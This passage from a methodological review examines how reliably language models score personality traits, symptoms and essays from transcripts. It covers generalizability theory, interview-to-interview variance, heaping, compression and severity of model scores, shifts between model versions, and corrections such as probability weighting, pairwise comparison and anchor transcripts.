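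When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before rating the traits, agreement between models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34. They suggest that written reasoning amplifies each model's own way of interpreting a transcript. Llama also put more people in the middle of the scale under this prompt, which may have contributed, because intraclass correlations fall when a scorer separates people less.

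Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a big change to a prompt. The trait studies discussed so far include almost no evidence on small changes, such as listing the traits in another order, so the evidence here comes from other rating tasks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) cites work showing that minor rewordings can shift ratings significantly. It also cites a replication of 37 text-labelling tasks, where about 31 per cent of hypothesis tests gave wrong conclusions depending on the model, prompt and settings. Anyone who correlates trait scores with job performance or health therefore has reason to try more than one prompt before believing the result.

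### Splitting the error into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, combines several kinds of repetition in one calculation. Kishore's tutorial applies it to language models using simulated data. In the example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for an extension, and three models score every message five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions, giving 7,200 ratings. Kishore generated all the ratings from variances chosen in advance, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real model.

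The researcher first decides what the scores should tell apart, which is messages in the tutorial and would be people in trait scoring. The researcher then lists the conditions that shouldn't affect the scores, which the theory calls facets. Here the facets are the wording, the model and the run. Only wordings that keep the same rubric belong on the list, because a rewording that adds a criterion creates a different instrument.

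A statistical model then splits the variation in the ratings among these sources:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between messages | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Some wordings give higher scores to everyone | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Some models give higher scores to everyone | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Wordings rank the messages differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Models rank the messages differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
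| A wording's severity depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Pairings of wording and model rank the messages differently | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Reruns, plus anything unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

If the aim is to rank people or to correlate their scores with something else, only the sources that reorder them count as error. The generalizability coefficient divides the variance the researcher wants by that variance plus the error:

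$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_q n_m n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between the things scored, and $n_q$, $n_m$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wordings, models and runs averaged. The subscripts $pq$, $pm$ and $pqm$ mark the three kinds of reordering in the table, and $r$ marks the reruns.

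With one wording, one model and one run, the coefficient is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. The same table gives about 0.93 for agreement among the five reruns of a single setup. That figure is higher because a model's peculiarities repeat when it rereads the same message under the same wording, so they are counted as real differences between messages, giving (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/1.475 = 0.93.

Researchers can also use the formula to plan a study. Five reruns of one setup raise the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run on each of three models raises it to 0.87. Two wordings on each of two models raise it to 0.88 with four calls per message, and four wordings on each of three models raise it to 0.93.

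When the exact score matters, as with a cut-off, the rows for severity also count as error, and the figure for a single call drops to 0.67. A researcher who doesn't want to generalise to other models might instead treat these three as the instrument. The score then measures their shared rating, and the figure for twelve calls rises from 0.93 to 0.98. This is legitimate as long as the researcher states that the scores describe the shared rating of those three models.

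Real studies rarely include enough models to estimate all of this well. In Kishore's example with three models, the 95 per cent interval for the variance in model severity runs from 0.02 to 4.14, which is too wide to be much use. Wordings are easier to add than models, and Kishore recommends six to ten.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies generalizability theory to real scores. Two trained human raters and seven models graded 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese, who had each written two stories and two emails. The human raters were more reliable overall, though the models did reasonably well on the stories. Combining human and model scores improved reliability. The study covers only 30 writers and no interviews, but it shows that reliability can depend on the task a person gets, which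 matters for interviews too.

### Internal consistency describes the people scored

Researchers who have a model fill in an inventory can also compute its internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to different items go together. It needs one run and no human scores, so it is tempting to report. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains why it reveals little about the scorer. (This is Louis Yiven Zhu of Oxford, not the Kent State researcher.)

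Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers, each against a ten-point checklist, and got 4.72 per cent of the marks wrong. The internal consistency of its marks was 0.522. Zhu computed the same statistic on the correct marks for the same answers and got 0.523. A marker who made no mistakes would therefore get almost the same value as the model, so 0.52 should not be read as the model's reliability. In a simulation with the error rate held at 4.72 per cent, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

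Mistakes can raise internal consistency. When a model makes the same mistake on several items for one answer, the mistake affects the statistic just as a real feature of the answer would. In an interview, for example, a model might decide from one story about a missed train that the speaker is disorganised, and rate all nine conscientiousness items to match. Its ratings would be very consistent whether or not the story was typical of the speaker.

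The generalizability coefficient is also a ratio, so it rises when the people being scored differ more. A scorer with the same errors will look more reliable on the varied diary sample than on a uniform group of first-year students. Zhu therefore wants reliability figures reported with the spread of the sample, and criticises a paper that took reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't do the task.

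Zhu gives a similar warning to anyone who sorts people by a cut-off. Generalizability theory's index for pass marks lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability of a correct decision. The index was 0.52 to 0.74 at pass marks where Claude's decisions were right 90 to 96 per cent of the time, and only 0.54 to 0.68 for the error-free marks.

### What happens when the interview counts as error

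Kishore's tutorial has one text per learner, and the Kent State data likewise have one interview per person. Applying the method to traits means adding the interview as a source of error, because the person would have said something else on another day or in answer to other questions.

Suppose the scores on a five-point scale have these variances, which are invented:

| Source of variation | Variance |
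|---|---|
| Lasting differences between people | 0.50 |
| Differences between interviews with the same person | 0.20 |
| Models rank people differently | 0.10 |
| Wordings rank people differently | 0.04 |
| Reruns | 0.06 |

The total is 0.90. A rerun repeats everything except the last row, so rerun agreement is 0.84/0.90, or 0.93. Only the first row carries over to a new interview with a new model and a new wording, and there the reliability is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56. With $n_i$ interviews per person, the coefficient becomes

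$$E\rho^2=\frac{0.50}{0.50+\dfrac{0.20}{n_i}+\dfrac{0.10}{n_m}+\dfrac{0.04}{n_q}+\dfrac{0.06}{n_i n_m n_q n_r}}$$

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One interview, one model, one wording, one run | 0.56 |
| Five reruns | 0.59 |
| Three models | 0.63 |
| Four interviews | 0.71 |
| Four interviews, three models | 0.80 |

The reliability of a score from a single interview cannot exceed 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, however many model calls are used, because the interview variance of 0.20 does not shrink. Four interviews read once by one model reach the same reliability. This is inconvenient for researchers, because extra model calls cost cents, while extra interviews take participants' time.

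A researcher with only one interview per person also could not detect the gap, because varying models, wordings and runs on those transcripts would not separate the 0.20 from the 0.50. The researcher would count both as differences between people and estimate a reliability of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, when the scorer's true reliability is 0.56.

### A second transcript from the same person

There is little direct evidence on how large the interview's share is for language models. The closest comes from Ringwald and colleagues' study of daily diaries. Scores from one half of a person's entries agreed fairly well with scores from the other half, with an average split-half reliability of 0.70 across the domains of psychological trouble. If the 0.70 describes the full set of about fifteen entries, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.13 for a single one-minute entry. If it describes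 only half the entries, the figure is about 0.24. Either way, one minute of talk about one event is a poor basis for a trait score, and the method works because it combines many entries. Both halves also come from the same two or three weeks, so a bad fortnight would raise a person's scores in both.

The Facebook study covers a longer period. Each model scored two consecutive years of posts separately, which gives three kinds of repeated scores for the same people. In the table, the rerun figures are intraclass correlations for a single run. The other columns are correlations between averages of ten runs, adjusted for age and sex.

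| Trait | Rerun, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rerun, GPT-4o | Gemini against GPT-4o, same posts | Gemini, one year against the other | GPT-4o, one year against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

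For every trait, scores changed more when the year of posts changed than when the model did. Averaging the two models' scores helped a little, and the correlations between years then ranged from 0.44 for conscientiousness to 0.60 for openness. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that traits last and show in everyday language. That is plausible, but posting habits also last, so someone who shares concert photos every year could get a steady openness score without being especially open.

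Personality questionnaires give more stable scores, even over longer gaps. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) cites correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 between questionnaires that people took six years apart. It also cites a study of 2,060 people interviewed twice, a year apart, in which interviewers' ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35. A low correlation for a scorer that reads interviews is therefore partly due to the interviews themselves.

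Hickman and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recorded 99 students answering the same six job-interview questions on two occasions, typically eleven days apart. They scored the interviews with older machine-learning models, trained on other interviews, that used voice and facial expression as well as words. Scores from the two interviews correlated at about 0.46 on average for models trained on self-reports and 0.50 for models trained on interviewers' ratings, but individual correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. An earlier version of the study, which used broad word categories instead of exact words and phrases, had higher averages, from 0.51 to 0.68 depending on the training data. People who tell a different story on the second occasion use different words, even when they talk about the same kind of thing.

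They then scored the first interview with one model and the second with a model trained on different people, so both the day and the scorer changed. Among models trained on interviewers' ratings, the correlation was still 0.66 for extraversion and 0.53 for conscientiousness, but it fell to 0.31 for openness, 0.19 for agreeableness and 0.05 for emotional stability. For emotional stability, the models trained on self-reports had an average correlation of 0.76 when each was compared with itself, but only 0.29 when compared with one another. Each model apparently measured something stable about the speakers, such as the pitch of their voices, but different models measured different things, so at most one of them can have measured emotional stability well.

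*Beyond traditional interviews*, another study of video interviews, followed people over seven months and found trait scores "somewhat stable" but below the usual standards. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* found a more favourable average of 0.72, but it scored job competencies rather than traits. *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) checked both the split-half and test–retest reliability of trait scores from chatbot interviews. All this work predates zero-shot scoring or doesn't use it, and none of the interview studies discussed so far had a language model score the traits of people who took the same interview on two different days.

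### How much people say, and what they are asked

Part of the variation in scores between interviews comes from the interviews' length. At Kent State, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the first 100 words of each transcript, the first 1,000, or the whole transcript. The length changed the predicted levels of all five traits. With 100 words, the model rated more than 200 people high on openness, compared with about 50 by self-report. At that length, most correlations between the model's ratings and the questionnaire were below 0.06.

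The correlations peaked at 1,000 words, at 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and fell slightly with the full transcript. The drop may not be real, because elsewhere in the same article the model reaches 0.25 for conscientiousness on full transcripts. The errors for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism were largest on average with the full transcript, so more text didn't bring the scores closer to the questionnaire scores.

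Shortening a transcript also changes which topics it covers. The first 100 words would hardly get beyond the opening question about the day before, so the test can't separate the effect of having little text from the effect of having text only about that day. Scoring 1,000 words from different parts of the interview would help, and would give the split-half figure that the study lacks.

People also say less to some interviewers than to others. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* (Sylvara, Wang and colleagues) compared human interviewers with a chatbot, using the same fifteen questions. Interviewees averaged 48 words per question with the chatbot and 166 with the human interviewers, even though the human interviewers had asked for brief answers.

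The samples differed, so the chatbot isn't the only possible cause. The people interviewed by humans were Swiss employees who spoke Swiss German, while those interviewed by the chatbot were American students and workers who typed. Typing alone probably accounts for much of the gap. Still, an employer who replaces a phone interview with a typed chat and keeps the same scorer should expect different scores, and probably less repeatable ones.

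The questions asked in an interview matter as much as its length. Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, had OpenAI's o3-mini read interviews with patients at high risk of schizophrenia and estimate their scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which a clinician had filled in separately. Some interviews were semi-structured and covered unusual beliefs, hallucinations and similar experiences, and the others were open conversations. Symptoms are not traits, but the comparison still applies because the model, the prompt and the rating scale were the same for both kinds of interview.

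For 374 semi-structured interviews in English, the model's totals correlated 0.58 with the clinicians', and its average of 36 was close to the true average of 38. For 238 open interviews, the correlation was 0.39 and the model's average was only 28. The scale has 24 symptoms, and an absent symptom scores 1, so the lowest possible total is 24. An average of 28 therefore means the model rated the typical patient as almost free of symptoms. Nobody had asked these patients whether they felt anxious or guilty, and the model scored symptoms that weren't discussed as absent.

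The intraclass correlations, 0.73 for semi-structured and 0.42 for open interviews, are higher than the plain correlations because Chen and colleagues chose a form that describes an average of ratings. For a single rating, 0.73 becomes about 0.57. The model came within one point of the clinician on each symptom more often in open interviews (0.88) than in semi-structured ones (0.84), but patients in this group have few severe symptoms, so a scorer can usually come within a point by answering 1. The gap in correlation between interview types nearly vanished in the smaller set of foreign-language transcripts, where the correlations were 0.54 and 0.53, though the model still scored the open interviews too low.

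### Has the person changed?

In generalizability theory, a researcher who wants to measure something lasting counts the difference between two interviews as error. For someone monitoring a patient's mood, changes in mood between interviews are signal. If half of the 0.20 in the invented example reflects how people really felt on the day, and the other half reflects which topics happened to come up, the same single score has a reliability of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, as a measure of how the person was that day, compared with 0.56 as a measure of the lasting trait.

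In the diary data, language models picked up passing states as well as lasting differences between people. Daily changes in the models' scores correlated with daily changes in the questionnaire scores at 0.20 to 0.43, depending on the domain. The models' daily scores also tracked seven other measures, including mood and stress, in almost the same pattern as the questionnaire scores did. So when a person's score differs from one diary to the next, part of the difference is a real change in the person.

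A single day's interview gives a model little basis for telling the two apart. Zhu and colleagues report that, for the student who had just been through sorority recruitment, the model also raised her conscientiousness score because she mentioned finished assignments, and overlooked that she had woken late and felt disorganised. Conventional assessment has the same difficulty, as they acknowledge, because an interviewer who meets someone once, in a good week, can make the same mistake.

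Researchers can design studies to separate temporary states, such as mood, from measurement error. Interviewing people twice on the same day with different questions shows how much the topic affects scores, since mood has had little time to change. Interviewing them a month apart with the same questions introduces the effects of events in between and of practice, because people polish their stories. A short mood questionnaire before each interview then shows how much of the additional score change tracks self-reported mood.

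The example variances also show how large a change in score has to be to distinguish it from measurement error. If the same model scores both interviews with the same wording, any consistent tendency to score a given person too high or too low cancels out, leaving only the variation between interviews and between reruns. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 2 × (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.52. A person's score has to move by 1.96 × √0.52, or about 1.4 points, to fall outside the range expected for 95 per cent of people who haven't changed. That is twice the 0.7 points by which people typically differ from the average on this five-point scale. Averaging four interviews at each time point halves the threshold to 0.7. If the provider updates the model between the two dates, these tendencies no longer cancel, and everyone's scores may shift as well.

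Giving the model a patient's previous score makes its scores steadier without making them better evidence of stability. Chen and colleagues studied 153 patients with at least two visits. Using the clinician's previous score to predict the new one gave a root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, of 7.19 points. The model did worse when given only the new transcript, but its error fell to 6.32 when it was also given the previous transcript and score. For a clinic, this is a sensible way to get a more accurate rating. But a model given last month's score will tend to stay near it, so a high correlation between the two months would partly reflect the prompt, and a patient who had suddenly got worse might look more stable than they were.

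## What does a score of 4 out of 5 mean?

An inventory's key shows which answers add up to a 4, and its norm group shows how many people score that high. In *From direct scoring to cue integration*, for example, 374 participants, mostly working adults in their twenties, filled in a 60-item Big Five inventory, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9.

| Trait | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
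|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Neuroticism | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Openness | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In this group, a 5 is low for agreeableness and high for neuroticism.

A zero-shot score comes with neither a key nor a table like this one. The model usually reads each transcript in a separate call, so it can't compare the speaker with those it has already scored. A person who has read fifty interviews can tell that the next speaker is more anxious than most, but the model has only the prompt, one transcript, and whatever it learned from its training text about how people use a scale from 1 to 5.

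The scores can therefore be wrong even when they rank people in roughly the right order. They may cluster on a few values (heaping), cover too little of the scale (compression), or be too high or too low for everyone (severity).

### Heaping

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models rate how fearful, negative or grandstanding political texts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The texts were survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements and statements from congressional hearings. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Other models favoured other numbers, and no model's distribution of scores matched that of the human judges.

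Models probably favor certain numbers because those numbers are far more common in their training text. In one large public collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each. On a scale from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, so they may use only a dozen or so of the 101 steps. Averaging over several models, as Ringwald and colleagues did with their diaries, produces some of the values in between.

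Mild heaping, where many people get the same score, has fairly little effect on a correlation but may make a cut-off hard to use. Suppose 15 of 100 applicants get a 5, 60 get a 4 and the rest score lower. An employer with 30 places can give 15 to the applicants who scored 5, but then has to fill the other 15 from 60 people with the same score.

For personality, the best evidence is a remark about a pilot. *From direct scoring to cue integration* reports that models scoring on a 1-to-5 scale mostly gave 3s and 4s, so the study switched to a nine-point scale.

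*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (July 2026) audited how nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated answers to job interview questions such as "tell me about a time you failed". The prompt named the employer and the level of the job, and offered five verdicts from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Of 4,600 ratings, 77.2 per cent were "Leaning Hire", the middle category, 14.0 per cent were "Leaning No Hire", 8.4 per cent were "Hire" and 0.43 per cent were "Strong Hire". No model ever chose "No Hire". The effective number of categories was 2.03, compared with 5 if the models had used all five verdicts equally often.

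That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the 4,600 ratings cover only ten answers, one per question, which the models rated repeatedly. The answers came from a popular online collection of sample interview answers, so they may all be about equally good. No human interviewer rated them, and a sensible interviewer might also have put most of them in the same category. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether the models fail to use the scale or the ten answers don't differ much. The audit also reports that the type of question changes the rating of identical answers, but its design can't show this because each question had its own answer.

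Disagreements between models are more informative, because every model read the same ten answers. GPT-5.4 pro always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4 mini always rated them "Leaning Hire".

### Compression

A compressed scorer rates people too high if they are low on a trait and too low if they are high on it. *From direct scoring to cue integration* reports large errors of this kind. Participants talked for a few minutes about characters in a picture, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 each rated their traits from the transcripts. The 38 people who scored 3 or less for agreeableness on the inventory averaged 2.4 out of 9, but DeepSeek gave them an average of 6.7. The 26 people with the highest neuroticism averaged 7.7 on the inventory and 4.1 from DeepSeek. The researchers suggest that the models avoid extreme judgments and tend towards a socially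 acceptable middle.

Most of this could arise without any compression. People selected for extreme questionnaire scores will get middling scores from any scorer that correlates weakly with the questionnaire. DeepSeek's neuroticism scores correlated with the inventory at only 0.045. A scorer with that correlation and the inventory's exact average and spread would have given the 26 most neurotic people about 3.9, below DeepSeek's 4.1. For agreeableness, where the correlation was 0.18, the same calculation gives about 5.5 for the least agreeable people. The weak correlation therefore accounts for roughly three of the 4.3 points of error for this group, and the remaining 1.2 need another explanation.

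The study's figures for overall error are better evidence that the levels were off. GPT-5.4's extraversion scores correlated at 0.46 with the inventory, so after the best linear adjustment they would have explained 21 per cent (0.46 squared) of the variation in inventory scores. Without adjustment, they explained 7 per cent. For agreeableness, the unadjusted scores correlated slightly with the inventory, but their squared error was 39 per cent larger than if everyone had been given the group's average.

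*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether language models compress essay scores toward the middle of the scale. On Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000, twelve models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern by themselves, so the paper also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored separately. It sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared the models with the second person's, so that the first person's errors could not create the pattern. Every model still compressed the scores in two of the four sets. Compression was absent in the third set, and in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the models spread the essays out more than the human rater did.

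Compression thus seems real but depends on the material. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found it in a task without transcripts, where GPT-5 scored clock drawings from a test for cognitive decline. GPT-5 scored the worst drawings too high and the best too low, even when the prompt included examples from the full range of scores.

### Severity

Suppose two scorers rate the same five people for extraversion from 1 to 5, and an employer invites everyone who scores at least 3.5.

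| Person | Scorer A | Scorer B | Invited under A | Invited under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes |

Scorer B's score is always 2 plus half of Scorer A's, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. However, Scorer B selects four people while Scorer A selects only two. Scorer B's scores are spread half as widely as Scorer A's and are 0.3 points more lenient on average.

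Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, made 880 scorers by combining eleven open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each scorer read the same 189 interviews and estimated each participant's total, from 0 to 24, on an eight-question depression questionnaire. A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen, and 30 per cent of the participants had one.

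Lin measured ranking by the chance that a model scores someone with a positive screen above someone without one. That chance was almost the same for the typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B (0.81) and Mistral 7B (0.80). But among 100 people, 30 of them with a positive screen, Qwen would flag 24, about 8 of them unnecessarily, and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80, about 51 of them unnecessarily, and miss only one. Near the middle of the range, a model flagged another 13 people per 100 for each extra point by which it overrated people on average.

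Small changes to the prompt also shifted the level of the scores. Some versions labelled the answers with letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". Reversing only the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. The choice of model explained 30 per cent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5 per cent.

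These were symptoms rather than traits, and Lin used fairly small models, with at most 21 billion parameters, that had to answer without reasoning first. Within the study, larger models ranked people more accurately, but their score levels were no closer. Models larger than those tested might do better. In personality scoring, Matšenas and colleagues found that score levels differed significantly from the questionnaire's for agreeableness as well as extraversion.

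### The essay-scoring audit

The most thorough measurement of severity comes from scoring essays, not from scoring traits in interviews. Sunkavalli published this audit in August 2026, having fixed his hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, using the official rubric, which gives up to 200 points for each of five skills. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored every essay at least three times.

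On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B was at the lenient end, averaging 30 points above the human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at the severe end, averaging 189 points below them. The two models differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000, yet their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53. The correlations for all twelve models were between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing a model by its correlation would have seen almost no difference between them.

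The two trained people who scored the English essays differed in average severity by about 1 per cent of the scale. On the same essays, the most and least severe of the eleven models differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, because the extremes of eleven models will naturally differ more than two people do. The standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the models as between the two people.

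Averaging more runs didn't help, because a severe model scores severely on every run. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved each model's average by no more than 9 points. Rewording the rubric mattered more. A paraphrase considerably changed the models' order of severity in English but barely changed it in Portuguese. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also shifted severity by up to about 0.8 of a standard deviation, in a direction that depended on the model.

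The audit then compared older and newer versions of the same models. A positive number means that the newer version was more lenient.

| Change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to plausibly be due to chance. They didn't follow a pattern, since two successive updates of Claude Sonnet moved scores in opposite directions. If a school scored one class with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good class with Sonnet 4.6, the second class would score 133 points lower, about three quarters of a standard deviation in the human scores. Someone who tracks a patient's neuroticism over a year faces the same risk if the model is updated in that time. The provider also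 cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 during the study, before he could use it on the English essays.

Two of the audit's predictions failed. Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity while agreement with human scores stayed the same, but in four of the five cases the agreement changed too. He had also asked whether correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with the human scores, and any such effect was too small to detect. Severity therefore matters a great deal to someone who uses the scores as they stand, and perhaps little to someone who is only choosing a model. (On halo, a fair comparison gave no credible evidence that the models were worse than trained people.)

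The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from online correction platforms, and nothing is known about the individual raters. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too severe depends on those scores, but the 219-point spread between models does not. The models also had to answer in a few words, without reasoning first. Essay graders have an official rubric, whereas prompts for personality traits are usually looser, so there is little reason to expect smaller differences in trait scoring.

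### Probability-weighted scores and described scale points

A model computes a probability for every number on the scale, and a temperature of zero throws away all but the likeliest one. A probability-weighted score keeps them:

$$s=\frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$, and the sums run over the numbers on the scale. Suppose a model gives one interviewee probabilities of 0.25 for a 3, 0.60 for a 4 and 0.15 for a 5, and gives another 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 for the same scores. Both would normally get a 4, but their weighted scores are 3.9 and 3.6.

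Weighting each possible score by the probability the model gives it breaks up ties, and in the tests by Licht and colleagues it usually brought the scores closer to the human ones. It has little effect when the model is nearly certain of a single number, as Llama 3.3 70B usually was, so that model's scores stayed bunched. Weighting doesn't correct for how harshly or leniently a model scores. It also moves scores slightly away from the ends of the scale, because a weighted score reaches 5 only if every other number has a probability of zero.

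A practical obstacle is that many commercial models don't reveal all the probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the list of probabilities lacked at least one of the nine numbers for over 90 per cent of the texts. Averaging many runs at a higher temperature estimates the same quantity but costs more.

Another remedy is to describe in the prompt what each number means or to give an example of it. Licht and colleagues tried examples placed at set points on the scale and found no consistent gain over five random examples. Random examples improved the ranking, especially for small models. They raised Qwen2.5 7B's rank correlation with the human scores for fear of immigration from 0.63 to 0.81. But they could also move the scores further from the human ones. When Llama 3.1 8B rated grandstanding, five examples raised its rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but increased its typical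 error from 0.16 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Descriptions change the scores. Lin found that the share of people flagged fell by a median of 27 percentage points when models were told to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent. Such an instruction is worth adding when it makes the prompt match what the researcher means by a low score. Researchers still have to check whether a described 4 corresponds to a 4 on the questionnaire, using data from people who have filled it in.

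### Comparing transcripts in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is angrier than to rate the anger of each. A researcher can ask a model the same kind of question, such as which of two interviewees seems more conscientious, and turn the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

The scores $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the values that make the observed choices most likely. If one interviewee's score is 1 higher than another's, the model should pick the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time.

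A model that only chooses between two transcripts can't give too many of them the same score, and it can't be lenient or severe. Its choice may depend on which transcript comes first, so researchers present each pair in both orders. The amount of text is a bigger problem, because the 518 Kent State interviews would make 133,903 pairs, each about 6,000 words long. In practice, a sample of the pairs is enough, and each text in the advertisement data appeared in only about 20 comparisons.

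For human judges, comparisons give more reliable measurements than direct ratings. Licht and colleagues expected the same of models. Comparisons did better than plain direct scores, but probability-weighted direct scores did as well as comparisons or better. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's weighted scores for the advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human scores, against 0.87 for its comparisons. These were short political texts, and the results might be different for personality in long interviews.

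Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to everyone's score leaves every probability the same, so the scores show only how people differ from one another. A group of fifty very anxious people and a group of fifty calm people could produce the same set of scores. A new interviewee has no score until the model compares them with some of the others.

### Standardising and norm tables

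Standardising is the simplest way to remove a scorer's level and spread. The researcher subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}$$

In the employer example, Scorer A's scores have an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.02, and Scorer B's have an average of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.51. After standardisation, the five people's scores are −1.37, −0.39, −0.39, 0.59 and 1.57 under both scorers, so any cut-off on the standardised scale selects the same people.

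However, the standardised score depends on who else was in the group. Person 4 got a 4 from Scorer A, which became 0.59, above average. Suppose the same person, with the same transcript and the same 4, were in a group where Scorer A gave the other four people 4.5, 4.5, 5 and 5. The average would be 4.6 and the standard deviation 0.37, so the person's standardised score would be −1.60, the lowest in the group.

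Standardising scores matters less to a researcher who only wants to correlate extraversion with income within one sample, because a correlation ignores each variable's average and spread. It does harm when the researcher compares groups or dates. Standardising firefighters and students separately would give both groups the same average. If a treatment made every patient calmer by the same amount, standardising the before and after scores separately would hide the improvement. Standardising also can't separate tied scores or undo compression at only one end of the scale.

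A norm table avoids this by fixing the comparison group. The researcher scores a large sample that represents some population and records the percentile of each score. Later interviewees are compared with that sample rather than with whoever was interviewed in the same week.

The comparison sample has to be fairly large. With 374 people, a percentile near the middle is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, and with 1,000 people by about 3. Everyone in the sample has to go through the same kind of interview, and the same scorer has to read the transcripts, so an inventory's published norms can't replace this sample.

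The table also can't distinguish between people who get the same score. If 60 per cent of people get a 4 and 15 per cent get a 5, then a 4 covers everything from the 25th to the 85th percentile. The table also goes out of date when the model changes. A shift as large as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the old table to about the 23rd, if the scores follow a bell curve.

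### Anchor transcripts

Anchor transcripts are a fixed set of transcripts with trusted human scores. The researcher has the model score them, sees how far off it is, and corrects its other scores accordingly. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays by drawing anchors at random and measuring the error on 400 other essays, 200 times over:

| Correction | Number of anchors | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
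|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

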